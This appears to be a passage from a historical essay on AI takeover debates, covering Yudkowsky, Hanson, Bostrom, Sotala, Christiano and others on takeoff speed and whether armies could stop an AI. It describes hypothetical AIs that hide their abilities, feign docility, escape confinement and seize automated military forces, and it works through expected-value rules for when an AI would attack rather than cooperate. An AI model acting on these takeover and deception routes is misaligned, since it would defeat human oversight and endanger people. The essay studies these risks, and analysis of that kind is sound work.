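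Yudkowsky then shortened the lead to fifty minutes. In this scenario, everyone's uploads already run at ten thousand times human speed, and one state discovers how to make its own think 50 percent faster. Fifty minutes is about a year of the uploads' time, so the faster ones gain an extra half-year of thought, in which they may discover further improvements. Yudkowsky also imagined a defence chief who learns of a better battery five minutes before it is in all of a rival's weapons. In our world, a promising laboratory result may take years to reach a factory. If machines could rebuild everything at once, he wrote, the laboratory result could set off a military crisis by itself.

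The danger in these examples depends on how much work can be done during the lead. Yudkowsky said that the first uploads would give their owners no special advantage if they arrived while computers were still slow and ran at a hundredth of human speed. In a day's lead, such an upload would do about as much thinking as a person does in fifteen minutes.

Yudkowsky did not believe in the scenario as a whole. He expected someone to use the powerful new computers to build a hostile AI by brute force, and the world to end soon afterwards. He told the story to support the narrower claim that races become less stable as the competitors bring more of their manufacturing and research inside their own machines. He did not rule out stability, and noted that people in Victorian times might have been surprised that a world with nuclear missiles had lasted as long as it had.

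In a comment he added an outcome with no single winner. Many AI projects might develop at the same pace, trade with one another, reach a compromise and take off together, without caring about people. Hanson's evidence that technology spreads does not rule this out, because information could leak freely between AIs while human brains remained unable to use it. A balance of power among the AIs would then not protect people.

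### Does winner-take-all mean war?

Hanson replied with *Total Tech Wars*, which opens with earlier comments by Shulman. Shulman thought that any American or Chinese president who understood the issues would very probably nationalise a company with such a lead. He also thought that a state with a lead in uploads might be able to disarm the world's dictatorships if it could keep the uploads loyal.

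In Shulman's version, the state's power matters before the takeoff, when police or soldiers could take over the company's offices without having to defeat a superintelligence. But the president would have to understand what the company was doing in time, which is impossible if the takeoff is over within a week of the first sign. If the government did nationalise the company, the leading project would belong to a country with an army and perhaps nuclear weapons, which its rivals would also have to take into account.

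Hanson was uneasy about this talk of total war, by which he meant a conflict in which each side believes that the other wants complete victory, that surrender is unacceptable and that one side's gain is always the other's loss. Such beliefs can be self-fulfilling, because once any substantial group thinks it is in a total war, others have to treat it as one. The war may involve no shooting for most of its course. Hanson noted that the best strategy is sometimes to grow quietly and convert resources into military power only for a final blow. A rival who watched only for missiles and tanks would then get very little warning.

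He accepted that something like this could happen with uploads. If computers were already cheap when one group made the last breakthrough in modelling the brain, that group could become enormously rich and might use its wealth to gain an overwhelming military advantage. But he thought this was a poor reason to treat every large technology as a war, because most conflicts in our society take place within a system of peace and property, where the winners rarely do the losers much harm. He also thought governments were bad at choosing which technological races to enter and tended to exaggerate the benefits of coming first.

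Yudkowsky disliked the name and called the scenario "winner take all" instead. He said it did not imply destructive combat or any military conflict. In *Singletons Rule OK* he defined a winner-take-all technology as one that tends to give a single local competitor the option of becoming a singleton, the one decision-maker at the top of a world order. A benevolent winner might not use the option, or might use it without hurting anyone or ordering them about. He thought a world without such an authority would be worse, because countless independent powers would waste enormous resources on defence and deterrence.

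Yudkowsky expected a hostile AI to take over rather than trade. In a comment under *Total Tech Wars*, he illustrated the choice with values of 10 for sharing technology and trading, and 1,000 for taking over the universe. Hanson answered that when everything is at stake, it doesn't much matter whether the winner shoots you or starves you. That is true for the losers, but an army can at least try to stop someone who is shooting. Yudkowsky argued that the winner might be so far ahead that there would be no fight.

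With his values, deterrence might also achieve little. He assumed that the AI already had a decisive advantage, so its attempt could not fail. If it could fail, with a chance of success p and a value of zero for failure, taking over would be worth 1,000p on average and trading would be worth 10. The AI should then try whenever p is above 1 percent, so armed forces would have to be about 99 percent certain of defeating it to make trade the better choice. If trading were worth 10 and taking over only 20, a 50 percent chance of defeating it would be enough. How far weapons can deter an AI therefore depends partly on what the AI wants and how much of it peaceful trade could provide.

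Yudkowsky also distinguished three ways in which a technology might develop. He called these technology landscapes.

| Landscape | If competitors keep their advances secret | If competitors share their advances |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Nobody takes all | Nobody takes all |
| Fairly steep | The leader pulls away and dominates | Nobody takes all |
| Cliffs, or advances that are hard to share | One competitor can take over the world | One competitor can still take over the world |

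The self-fulfilling prophecies that worried Hanson can occur only in the fairly steep landscape, where the outcome depends on whether people expect one another to cooperate. Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology probably belonged in that landscape and that AI belonged among the cliffs. Hanson replied that, for that to be true, AI would have to be far more winner-take-all than any previous technology, and that he had not yet seen a good enough argument that it would be.

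Armed force has a different use in each landscape. If progress is smooth, rival forces stay roughly matched and deter each other as usual. If it is fairly steep, force could back up an agreement to share by punishing anyone who hides a breakthrough. If there is a cliff, force is useful mainly before anyone reaches it, which makes an early attack tempting, especially since nobody may know exactly where the cliff is.

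### "Team lead times and reaction times"

On 30 November 2008, in a short post, *Stuck In Throat*, Hanson tried to summarise what he found hard to accept in Yudkowsky's view. The hardest part was the speed. As he understood it, an AI would go from much stupider than humans to much smarter in less than a week, perhaps doubling in ability every hour. This was far out of line with past growth and with what most AI researchers had told him. He wrote that the key issues came from the timescale "being so much shorter than team lead times and reaction times".

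A lead time is how far one research team is ahead of the next, and a reaction time is how long the others take to respond. Hanson was writing about research teams, but the comparison also works for armies. To see why the comparison matters, take a hypothetical AI that starts with a millionth of the capacity of the rest of the world. If the rest of the world's capacity stays fixed, the AI reaches parity after 20 doublings, since 2^20 is about a million.

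| Time to double | From a millionth to parity | From a thousandth to parity | Advantage from a one-day lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 20 hours | 10 hours | about 17 million times |
| One month | 20 months | 10 months | about 2 percent |
| One year | 20 years | 10 years | about 0.2 percent |

With hourly doubling, an AI that starts a day early has overtaken the whole world before its nearest competitor begins. That leaves no time for deterrence between them, and a government that needs 30 days to respond is too late. With monthly doubling, a one-day lead gives the AI about 2 percent more capacity than its competitor, which is unlikely to let anyone disarm a nuclear power. If a government notices the AI at a thousandth of the world's capacity and responds within 30 days, the AI has only doubled once by then. With yearly doubling, it has grown by about 6 percent.

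Parity is a convenient end point for the calculation, but it isn't a military threshold. An AI with far less than half of all capacity could do terrible damage if it was very good at breaking into weapons systems. An AI with more than half could still be easy to destroy if all its capacity was in one data centre.

Assuming that the rest of the world stands still also favours the AI. If the AI doubles every month, it needs 40 months to catch up with a world that doubles every two months, and it never catches up with a world that also doubles every month. Hanson made roughly this point when he debated Yudkowsky at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011. An audience member asked whether a faster takeoff was more likely to be local, and both agreed that it was, if all other speeds stayed the same. Hanson added that a year would be a long time in an economy that doubled every month, so a takeoff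 that is fast by our standards might leave plenty of time for competitors who are also speeding up.

In *What Core Argument?* Hanson guessed that Yudkowsky had in mind about 20 orders of magnitude of growth, or 60 doublings, in roughly a week. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying he expected it to take some number of years to bring an AI to a critical point, then an improvement of between a hundred and a million times to reach nanotechnology, and further growth after that. A millionfold improvement is 20 doublings, the same as in the example, although Yudkowsky was thinking of the AI's ability and Hanson of something closer to economic output. An army could easily destroy the AI during the years before the critical point, but might have little reason to do so.

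Hanson raised two other doubts about reaction times. The AI's creators might slow its growth as it approached human level, to find out what it wanted. Uploads that thought faster than ordinary people might also be better at tracking and managing the AI. Hanson gave no figures, but uploads running at a thousand times human speed could do 30 days of thinking in about 43 minutes. Their missiles and soldiers would travel no faster, so faster thinking would help most if the main delay was in working out what was happening and agreeing on what to do.

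### A year to destroy the AI

In *What I Think, If Not Why*, on 11 December, Yudkowsky listed his positions without trying to justify them. One was that his core argument did not require a one-week takeoff, and he thought a two-year takeoff would support his conclusions as well. A fast processor of the time could carry out about 10^15 sequential steps in a week and about 10^17 in two years.

Hanson responded to this claim by remarking that if an AI became visible halfway through its takeoff, the world might have a year to destroy it. This is the debate's most direct suggestion that force could stop an AI during takeoff. Yudkowsky's reply relied on secrecy, which he thought was difficult to keep for two years but "hardly unheard-of".

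Yudkowsky questioned whether the world would see the AI in time. He didn't dispute, at least in this short answer, that the world could destroy it if it did. If the world can respond within 30 days, a two-year takeoff succeeds only if the project stays secret for about 23 of the 24 months, or if the AI makes itself too hard to destroy before then, for example by spreading across the internet as Yudkowsky had imagined in *Hard Takeoff*. He could therefore keep his conclusion with a longer takeoff, but he needed much stronger assumptions about secrecy.

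The history of the Manhattan Project gives some support to both men. The project, which built the first atomic bombs, was large and stayed secret from the public for years. But as Shulman and Armstrong mention, Soviet spies penetrated it extensively, and what they learned helped the Soviet Union test its own bomb in 1949. A project can therefore be hidden from the public but not from a rival government, which has an army. Even so, the Soviet Union used the information to catch up rather than to attack. A similar leak from an AI project might lead to a second AI project rather than an air strike.

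The two argued about secrecy again at Jane Street. Hanson said that information leaks in every industry, so teams don't usually get very far ahead. Yudkowsky said that anyone willing to spend more could keep secrets, and gave the example of the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence service. The example doesn't fit a takeoff that no army hears about, because the agency is part of the American military establishment, and at least one government with an army would therefore already know the secret.

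An audience member asked whether government secrecy might help one project pull ahead. Yudkowsky said he wasn't very afraid of government projects because governments had been so bad at basic AI research, though he allowed that this might change. Hanson thought it wise to keep a technology secret during a total war if it had strong military uses and few others. Otherwise, he thought, a country would usually gain more by contributing to the world's common pool of technology and drawing on it. Neither expected the leading project to be military, which helps explain why they spent so little time on how an AI might use the forces of the state that built it.

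### Telling the world about the plan

Hanson also thought that talk of a takeover could provoke an attack. Yudkowsky hoped to build a benevolent AI before anyone built a dangerous one, and Hanson told him that announcing a plan for an AI to take over the world sounded like declaring total war on everyone else. Yudkowsky objected that he had not stabbed anyone in the throat, and that he cooperated with the world whenever he went to the supermarket. He had also tried to design goals for the AI that would draw on the wishes of all humanity, partly to give well-meaning people less reason to fight over it.

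Hanson set aside whether "war" was the right word and asked Yudkowsky to imagine a human about to step on an ant. The human may not think of it as a war, but he could be in serious trouble if he reveals his intention and has badly underestimated the ant. Hanson concluded that if new AIs cannot in fact take over easily, projects that announce takeover plans could cause serious and harmful conflict.

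Hanson made a similar point in a comment under *Not Taking Over the World*, in which a dozen people stand around a magic ring that will make whoever grabs it first all-powerful. He said he would take the ring if he thought he would use it better than whoever else was about to take it, but the others might regard this as an act of war and kill him before he reached it. An AI project is similarly vulnerable before its takeoff. Its staff, building and electricity supply can all be attacked, and an attack is more likely if people believe the project will succeed.

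Hanson's warning was about people, but a misaligned AI would have the same reason to keep quiet. The more dangerous armies are to it, the more it gains by hiding. Military strength may therefore make a takeover attempt less likely but its preparation harder to detect.

### Tank factories at Jane Street

The most direct question about armies came from a man in the audience at Jane Street. He pointed out that an AI would have to deal with the world at the world's own speed. To take over by war, it would need weapons, which meant mines and factories, and however fast it could think, building a tank factory would take a long time.

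Yudkowsky answered with a variant of his argument about early humans. An alien watching them might have said that intelligence would not help them much, because their brains could not control ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins. Humans got around this limit by building their own factories, far faster than evolution had produced ribosomes, and Yudkowsky thought an AI could likewise get around our factories. As in the 2008 chapter, he suggested that it could design proteins and order them from a company, and he now put the delivery time at 72 hours.

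The total time still depends on how many deliveries the AI needs. The questioner's tanks would certainly be slow, but showing that an AI doesn't need tanks doesn't establish that it has a quick substitute.

The questioner asked whether the two speakers agreed about this. Hanson said that they agreed on the answer but framed it differently. He would assume that a box with as much mental capacity as the rest of human civilisation could do a great deal. His doubts were about how it would get that capacity. The leading critic of a local takeoff therefore barely challenged the account of how an AI would gain physical power. He did not bring up his earlier objections to self-sufficient factories or ask how the box would defend itself while it waited for its deliveries.

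## Bostrom's Superintelligence and the decisive strategic advantage, 2014–2018

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) put the claims of the blog debate into a common framework that separates the length of a takeoff, the size of the winner's lead, and the winner's means of taking over. This makes it easier to see which of the three is supposed to make armies irrelevant.

### Fast, moderate and slow

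Bostrom defined takeoff as beginning when a machine roughly matches an ordinary adult with modern tools and ending when it is vastly more capable than all of humanity combined. He sorted takeoffs into three categories by speed.

| Takeoff | Length | What humans could do | Rival projects taking off at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Minutes to days | Only simple or pre-planned actions | Highly unlikely |
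| Moderate | Months to years | Apply existing systems, but not develop new ones | Could go either way |
| Slow | Decades to centuries | Train experts, negotiate treaties, build new security systems | Highly likely |

The bands have soft edges. A chapter later, a fast takeoff can last weeks and a slow one can take "many years".

Bostrom compared the actions available in the longest fast takeoffs to opening the "nuclear suitcase", which a president uses to order a nuclear strike. He therefore allowed for some use of weapons, provided that someone had decided in advance when to use them. Armies have more scope in a moderate takeoff because they already exist. A government with six months could send soldiers to a laboratory, but it probably couldn't set up an international inspectorate.

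Bostrom expected governments to want to intervene. They would probably try to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to a takeoff. A powerful state might seize a foreign project by theft, threats or military conquest, or destroy it if the host country could not deter an attack.

Bostrom was less sure that governments would notice in time. He thought AI research might need only a personal computer, and that a secret project could pass itself off as an ordinary software company. Intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard in 2014, and officials might dismiss the subject as hype. He did not rule out a total intelligence failure.

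### How a takeoff speeds up

Bostrom expressed the speed of a takeoff as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled design effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be low around the human level. A project could buy more computers, and an AI that read with a ten-year-old's understanding but at a machine's speed might master the Library of Congress in a few weeks. Optimisation power would meanwhile rise, at first because a promising project attracts people and money, and later because the AI would do most of the work of improving itself. He called the point where the AI contributes more than everyone else the crossover.

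In one of Bostrom's examples, the AI's ability doubles every 18 months until the crossover, and recalcitrance keeps falling as the AI improves. The next doubling then takes 7.5 months, and the AI becomes a thousand times more capable within 17.9 months of the crossover. By the same equation, it needs about fifteen and a half months to become ten times as capable, but less than eleven weeks more to reach a thousand times. To respond before then, an army that needs 30 days would have to start by the time the AI was about 25 times as capable as at the crossover.

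This takeoff falls in the moderate band, yet it could still surprise a government that was tracking the AI's progress and expected it to continue at the same rate. Bostrom meant the example only as an illustration. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary for an online reading group, also treated the curve in his main diagram as an example rather than a prediction. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, but he could not rule out a slow one. For instance, the first human-level AI might already be running on a supercomputer too expensive to enlarge.

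### A lead large enough to rule the world

Bostrom used "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead in technology and other resources that would let its holder achieve complete world domination. Whether anyone gets one depends largely on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the gap between rivals.

To estimate that gap, he looked at six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union. The slower country was about 49 months behind with the fission bomb, 36 with the fusion bomb, 4 with satellites, 1 with human spaceflight, 4 with intercontinental missiles and 60 with missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. All of these gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. In a fast takeoff, the leader would almost certainly finish before anyone else had started.

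A moderate takeoff can produce the same result even if two projects overlap. Bostrom imagined a one-year takeoff, with nine months to the crossover and three more to superintelligence. A project with a six-month head start would reach superintelligence three months before its rival reached the crossover, and could use that time to disable the rival.

Hanson had argued that leaders lose their advantage because others copy them. Bostrom agreed that imitation helps followers, but he thought they could fall too far behind to benefit, like a racing cyclist who loses the shelter of the riders in front. A laggard might no longer understand the leader's advances well enough to use them. An AI would also have no disgruntled employees to sell its secrets.

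World domination requires overcoming everyone who resists, so how large a lead must be to be decisive depends on how strong other people's armies are. Bostrom's historical example was the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949. He thought the United States may have had, or been able to get, a decisive military advantage, and noted that Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann had advocated launching or threatening a first strike.

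A reader of *Superintelligence 7*, a discussion post that Katja Grace (2014) wrote for the same reading group, doubted that a few atomic bombs would have been enough. The Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and the reader guessed that it would have responded to the loss of some cities by overrunning the rest of Europe. If so, even a monopoly on atomic bombs would not have been decisive against a large conventional army.

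Bostrom gave several reasons why a state might not use a decisive strategic advantage. States seldom gamble everything they have, conspirators fear being overthrown by one another, and conquest by nuclear war would have done almost unthinkable harm. A single AI with open-ended goals might not be held back by the first two. A large enough technological lead would also remove much of the harm, and Bostrom imagined a state that could disarm all the others at the press of a button without injuring anyone. That is a much bigger lead than the United States had in 1945, and an AI with a smaller one would still have to fight.

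### From covert preparation to an open strike

Bostrom then described how a superintelligence might take over, on the assumption that it wanted to and had no peers. His sequence has four phases:

1. Programmers build an AI that can improve itself, though they still do most of the work.
2. The AI becomes better at AI design than they are, and its intelligence explodes.
3. The AI prepares in secret. It hides its abilities, pretends to be docile, gets out of any confinement and gathers money, computing power and human helpers.
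4. Once it no longer needs secrecy, it acts openly. It may begin with a strike that wipes out humanity and any automated systems that could resist it.

Bostrom's account does include existing weapons and governments. He wrote that an AI that was very good at hacking could hijack military robots, and that one skilled at social manipulation could persuade states to adopt some course of action. In the last phase, a superintelligence might take power by hijacking political processes, or by hacking into weapons that humans had built instead of inventing its own.

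But Bostrom thought these methods might be unnecessarily slow compared with building machinery that works at molecular speed. His main examples of a strike used new weapons that the AI had secretly spread around the world, and he used Yudkowsky's story of mail-ordered proteins to illustrate how an AI could make them. He gave the use of human weapons a minor place because it might be slower. Hacking a missile force would be faster, however, if molecular machinery took ten years to develop.

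Bostrom also doubted that automation would make a difference in the end. He named military and civilian drones, cloud computing and automated laboratories among the developments that might help an AI to control the world, but wrote, "A superintelligence's power resides in its brain, not its hands." He thought one cooperative human would probably be enough for the AI to complete the secret phase.

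This argument is more convincing for the AI he described than for a weaker one. His AI is already far beyond human ability when it starts to gather physical power, and he assumed it would avoid any plan whose failure humans could foresee. An AI only somewhat better than human experts might get very little from one helper but a great deal from a fleet of drones. Bostrom also did not say how long the secret preparation would last, although his preference for new weapons over existing ones depends on it.

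### "I Still Don't Get Foom"

Hanson replied in *I Still Don't Get Foom*, a 2014 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He accepted that machines would eventually be better than people at nearly all mental tasks, but still doubted that there could be a "local explosion", in which one small project outgrows the world within weeks.

Hanson argued that to do that, the project would have to improve software much faster than everyone else combined, and everyone else is already trying. Better software helps people write even better software, but it helps those outside the project nearly as much as those inside. He thought of intelligence as a collection of thousands of useful modules, with no single place to improve it. In nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen the choice between reasonable overall designs make a huge difference.

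He compared the idea to that of someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and involves iron and coal. This person might imagine a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the city square to make everyone bow down. But industry took thousands of inventions and is spread across thousands of places. If superintelligence is similar, no single project is likely to get far enough ahead to ignore the world's armed forces.

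In a note added that November, Hanson complained that Bostrom had given no argument for expecting a local explosion. That was too harsh, since Bostrom had spent a chapter on why an AI might improve quickly. But Bostrom wrote much less about why the AI would do so while the rest of the world did not, which was what Hanson wanted to know. Grace made a similar point in Bostrom's own terms, arguing that if most of an AI's improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, then the rest of the world is presumably improving about as fast.

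An army would fight with the technology available in the year of the takeoff, including its own AI. Bostrom's diagram obscures this because it shows humanity's combined ability as a flat line. Hanson took the line to mean that tools outside the AI project were barely improving, but Bostrom had fixed it at the 2014 level as a baseline.

### Could a rich AI beat an army?

Readers of *Superintelligence 7* discussed how much a project would have to grow before it could defeat the world, using the example of a team with a billion-dollar budget. Paul Christiano calculated that if the team became a thousand times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and that even a ten-thousandfold gain would give it only a modest share of world output.

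Another commenter thought the team would not need to outproduce everyone, since it might be enough to outmatch the armies of the northern hemisphere or steal what others made. Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to productive work than to war, which needs large investments in people and equipment. He thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to steal the world's resources without serious consequences.

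He conceded that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with the world as it was, because nobody had prepared for one. He would have been surprised if that was still true by the time human-level AI looked plausible. He thought the argument again depended on whether a rapid and unexpected jump in ability was possible.

Others brought up Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who each conquered an American empire with a few hundred Spaniards. One reader objected that many local people had joined them. Some years later, Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have local help too. He suggested a takeover might look like a third world war between human factions, with an AI manipulating events or advising one side. Such an AI would depend on existing armies but would not have to build or hack them. Kokotajlo also argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic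 advantage* (2019) that a single project could win even without a sudden jump.

### Sotala's lower bar

In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Kaj Sotala (2018) questioned whether a decisive advantage was the right thing to worry about. He proposed a weaker standard, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to threaten human society with catastrophe. He counted an event as catastrophic if it seriously harms human well-being worldwide and kills at least ten million people.

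The post summarises a book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019), which also appeared in Polish as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (2024). "Disjunctive" means there are many separate routes to disaster, so blocking one does not make people safe. Sotala gives the example of an AI that never has a decisive strategic advantage but still destroys humanity, and is itself destroyed in the process.

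An AI could meet the lower standard without being superintelligent. It may need only one "crucial capability", such as skill at cyberwarfare, biological warfare or social manipulation. Sotala pointed out that whoever is authorised to control a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war, "no superhuman smarts needed". An AI with such an arsenal would not have to invent a weapon, but it would first need access, which it might get by hacking, by deceiving officers or by being put in charge by a government.

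Retaliation also becomes important. Bostrom's AI strikes when nobody can stop it, but an AI with only a major advantage may have to act while armies can still hit back. Sotala used a simple rule from earlier work by Shulman. If P is the probability that an attack succeeds and U is the value the AI places on an outcome, a rational AI attacks when

P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation)

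This is the same kind of choice as the one between takeover and trade in the 2008 debate, except that cooperation may now be dangerous for the AI too. As an invented example, suppose the AI values success at 100, destruction at 0 and safe cooperation at 50. It would then attack only if its chance of success were above 50 percent. But if it believes there is an 80 percent chance that humans will destroy it even if it cooperates, cooperation is worth only 10, and a chance of success just above 10 percent is enough. This illustrates Sotala's point that an AI in imminent danger of destruction may rationally take large risks. Armed forces can therefore deter an AI only if it expects them to leave it alone if it cooperates.

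An AI that fears retaliation also has reason to use politics. Sotala suggested that it might find allies to protect it, or control a human organisation that nobody could attack without doing enormous damage to bystanders. A government with an army would be an obvious choice. The AI might then make threats to get more resources, without trying to take over the world immediately.

An AI that relied on the human economy for electricity would harm itself by wrecking that economy, so it would prefer attacks it could aim. Sotala contrasted firearms, which can hit chosen targets, with pandemics, which threaten everyone. He also listed extensive existing automation among the factors that make an attack more likely, because the AI would depend less on human workers. The drones and automated factories that Bostrom thought would make little difference to a superintelligence could therefore matter a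 great deal to a weaker AI.

Sotala also considered worlds with several AIs. An AI that expected a rival to win might attack early despite poor odds, and several such AIs might do catastrophic damage before anyone contained them. In another scenario, companies and governments hand over one function after another until AIs make all the decisions, without any attack. Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) had already included gradual handover among four ways for AIs to gain a decisive advantage. He noted that an AI that gained power this way might later find a way to become far more powerful.

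A major strategic advantage is different from a takeover, however. Killing ten million people would not give an AI lasting control, and armies might destroy it afterwards. Sotala linked the two by arguing that a catastrophe could weaken institutions and make long-term planning harder, which might allow another AI project to go even more badly wrong.

He accepted that planning for the most powerful possible AI is the conservative choice, as Yudkowsky had argued in 2001. But he warned that some defences might prevent an AI from gaining a decisive advantage without preventing a major one. Conventional armed forces could well be such a defence, since an army strong enough to stop an AI from ruling the world might still be unable to stop it from killing millions of people.

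## Gradual takeoff and the automation of armed forces, 2018–2023

Sotala pointed out that drones and automated factories matter more to a weak AI than to a superintelligence. This point becomes more important if weak AIs are around for years. Between 2018 and 2023, several writers discussed how AIs might take over in that case. Most of them gave armed forces a larger role than earlier writers had, mainly because they expected humans to put AI in charge of those forces.

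### What counts as gradual

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He likewise expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent a year in recent decades. If growth runs at 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent in successive years and then jumps to 100 percent, the economy is already 2.4 times its original size before the jump, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. If growth instead runs at 3, 3, 3 and 10 percent before the jump, the economy is only about 20 percent larger by then, and the takeoff is fast.

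"Slow" is a relative term here. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, compares the test with Bostrom's categories, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. Bostrom would have called Christiano's expected takeoff moderate, because Christiano expected a gap of years, rather than months or decades, between AI that makes the economy grow by 50 percent a year and AI that makes it grow by 100 percent.

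Christiano argued that it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so someone will build the slightly worse AI first. That AI would already transform the world, bringing growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the better one would. Slow takeoff therefore means that AI has a larger effect on the world sooner. Yudkowsky objected to this wording in 2021. The argument fails if ability has thresholds like the one in Fermi's reactor.

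Christiano thought economic output was a good indicator of AI's other effects, including large military advantages. Kokotajlo disagreed because he thought humans would probably lose their last chance to prevent a takeover before growth sped up. A state could also hand control of its air force to AI while its economy grew at 3 percent, and the growth figures would not show the change.

### Orders that nobody follows

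In a 2019 essay, Christiano wrote that an AI catastrophe would probably look different from the stereotype, in which a powerful, malicious AI surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage. He described the failure he thought more likely in two parts.

In the first part, society gives more and more decisions to AIs that are good at reaching measurable goals. An AI can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob work out whether he should, because success at that is hard to measure. As AIs get better at pursuing measurable goals, human reasoning has less and less influence on where society goes. Some states may try to slow down, but Christiano expected them to fall behind economically and militarily.

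The second part concerns AIs that seek influence. Training tries out a huge number of ways of thinking and keeps those that perform well. An AI that wants influence will perform well because good performance gets it more influence. It also has a reason to seem nice if its makers test for that. Such AIs would spend years making themselves useful, until humans could no longer recover from what Christiano called a "correlated automation failure". In such a failure, many automated systems go wrong together, probably during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Each failure puts other systems into unfamiliar conditions, which cause some of them to fail too.

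Christiano thought humans could also lose control without any visible catastrophe. As armies, police forces and government offices become more automated, their leaders depend on machinery they don't understand. One day a military leader might issue an order and nothing would happen. The leader would probably panic and call on other forces, which might not obey either.

One reader complained that this phrasing gave people the impression that no robot armies would seize control, and cited a Vox article as an example of that interpretation. Christiano agreed that robot armies were important to the second part, and said he considered control of the military a central example of influence. But he expected failure to come before a robot army could defeat a united humanity, since humanity could fail in easier ways than by losing a clean war. He thought that by the time robots were killing people,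 the chance to prevent it would have been gone for perhaps about a year.

Another reader found Christiano's essay too vague about whether AIs would have to control the military for a failure to be beyond recovery, or whether controlling basic infrastructure would be enough. The essay does not settle this, but obedient soldiers would surely make a difference. If AIs shut off a country's electricity, soldiers could retake the power stations, though many people might die first. But if the soldiers' vehicles and radios also depended on AI, they might not reach the stations.

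Christiano was more specific about war in a 2023 talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, which described the route to catastrophe he considered most likely. In that scenario, AIs design and run factories and data centres, write most computer code, run most investment firms and "would fight a war". People who still work in these fields rely on AI to tell them what is happening. AIs also do most of the policing and monitoring of other AIs. Christiano thought AIs would take over the fighting because decisions in war are quick and each side often makes a conflict complicated on purpose.

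He expected AIs to hold this much power even in futures that go well, where they could take over by acting together but don't want to. He called his conclusions speculative and put the outcomes he described at "tens of percent" rather than very likely. He also thought that if every deep-learning system of 2023 had turned on humans at the same time, people would probably have been all right.

### How an AI could inherit an army

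These accounts suggest a way for an AI to gain military power without inventing anything:

1. AI becomes useful to armed forces before any AI can defeat them.
2. Rival states give AI more control over weapons, logistics and command, because a state that holds back falls behind.
3. Humans may see the danger, but they have fewer and fewer forces that can act without AI.
4. The AIs use the forces they already run.

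Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, described the second and third steps in *Tales of Takeover in CCF World* (2023). CCF stands for compute-centric framework, a model of takeoff by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Alexander wrote that giving AIs control of the military sounds like a bad idea, but countries might have to do it to keep up with others that did.

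Alexander compared this to the European conquest of North America. A Native leader who was losing a war might offer the British a foothold in exchange for military aid, and his enemy would then have to make a deal with the French. People could see where this was leading but could not coordinate well enough to stop it. Similarly, the United States might use a few AIs in key areas to get ahead of China, China might do the same, and both might put off asking whether the AIs were safe. Alexander thought the situation with AI would be more confusing, because nobody would be sure which AIs were misaligned.

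However, the second step needs more support than an analogy. An army can use AI to plan supply routes and find targets while people still decide when to fire. This slows the army down, which would matter little in a long siege but might lose it a battle between drone fleets that react in seconds. Rivalry therefore gives states the most reason to let AI control their fastest weapons, though they could still keep other forces that work without it.

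If the handover happens, much of Yudkowsky's argument about armies no longer applies. An AI that already runs drones, arms factories and supply depots doesn't need a quick way to build its own machinery. The defenders' response time also means something different, because the AI may control the forces that are supposed to respond. Human plotters could exploit the military's dependence on AI too. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson suggested that powerful AI might replace the people whose cooperation a coup needs.

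### How much there is to inherit

An invented example shows why the length of the takeoff matters. Suppose AI runs 2 percent of the world's armed forces when the takeoff begins, and its share doubles every two years. After t years, the share is 2 × 2^(t/2) percent. The share can't exceed 100 percent, so the last column of the table shows a version in which the ratio of AI-run to human-run forces doubles every two years instead, and the share grows more slowly as fewer human-run forces remain.

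| Length of takeoff | AI-run share at the end | AI-run share if growth slows |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 2% | 2% |
| Two years | 4% | 4% |
| Four years | 8% | 8% |
| Six years | 16% | 14% |
| Eight years | 32% | 25% |
| Ten years | 64% | 40% |

An AI that takes off in a week would find almost no automated forces to inherit, so it would have to build or steal an army, or do without one. If takeoff lasted ten years, the AI might inherit most of the world's forces, or at least a large minority.

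But many gradual takeoffs are shorter than ten years. According to Alexander's summary in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within another year. In the example, AI would run only 8 percent of armed forces after those four years. For it to run 64 percent after three years, its share would have to double about every seven months. That seems much too fast for building new ships and aircraft, though states could install new software in existing ones more quickly.

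Davidson was also quite uncertain. Assuming that human-level AI arrived by 2100, he put the chance of a takeoff shorter than three months at about 10 percent and the chance of one longer than ten years at about 20 percent.

The example also assumes that military automation is at a low level when the takeoff starts. If armies have already been automating their forces for ten years, an AI that takes off in a week also finds 64 percent of those forces automated. The number of years of military automation before the takeover matters directly, and a long takeoff is only one way to get those years. Someone who expects a hard takeoff therefore can't assume that existing armies will be useless to the AI without also considering when the takeoff will happen.

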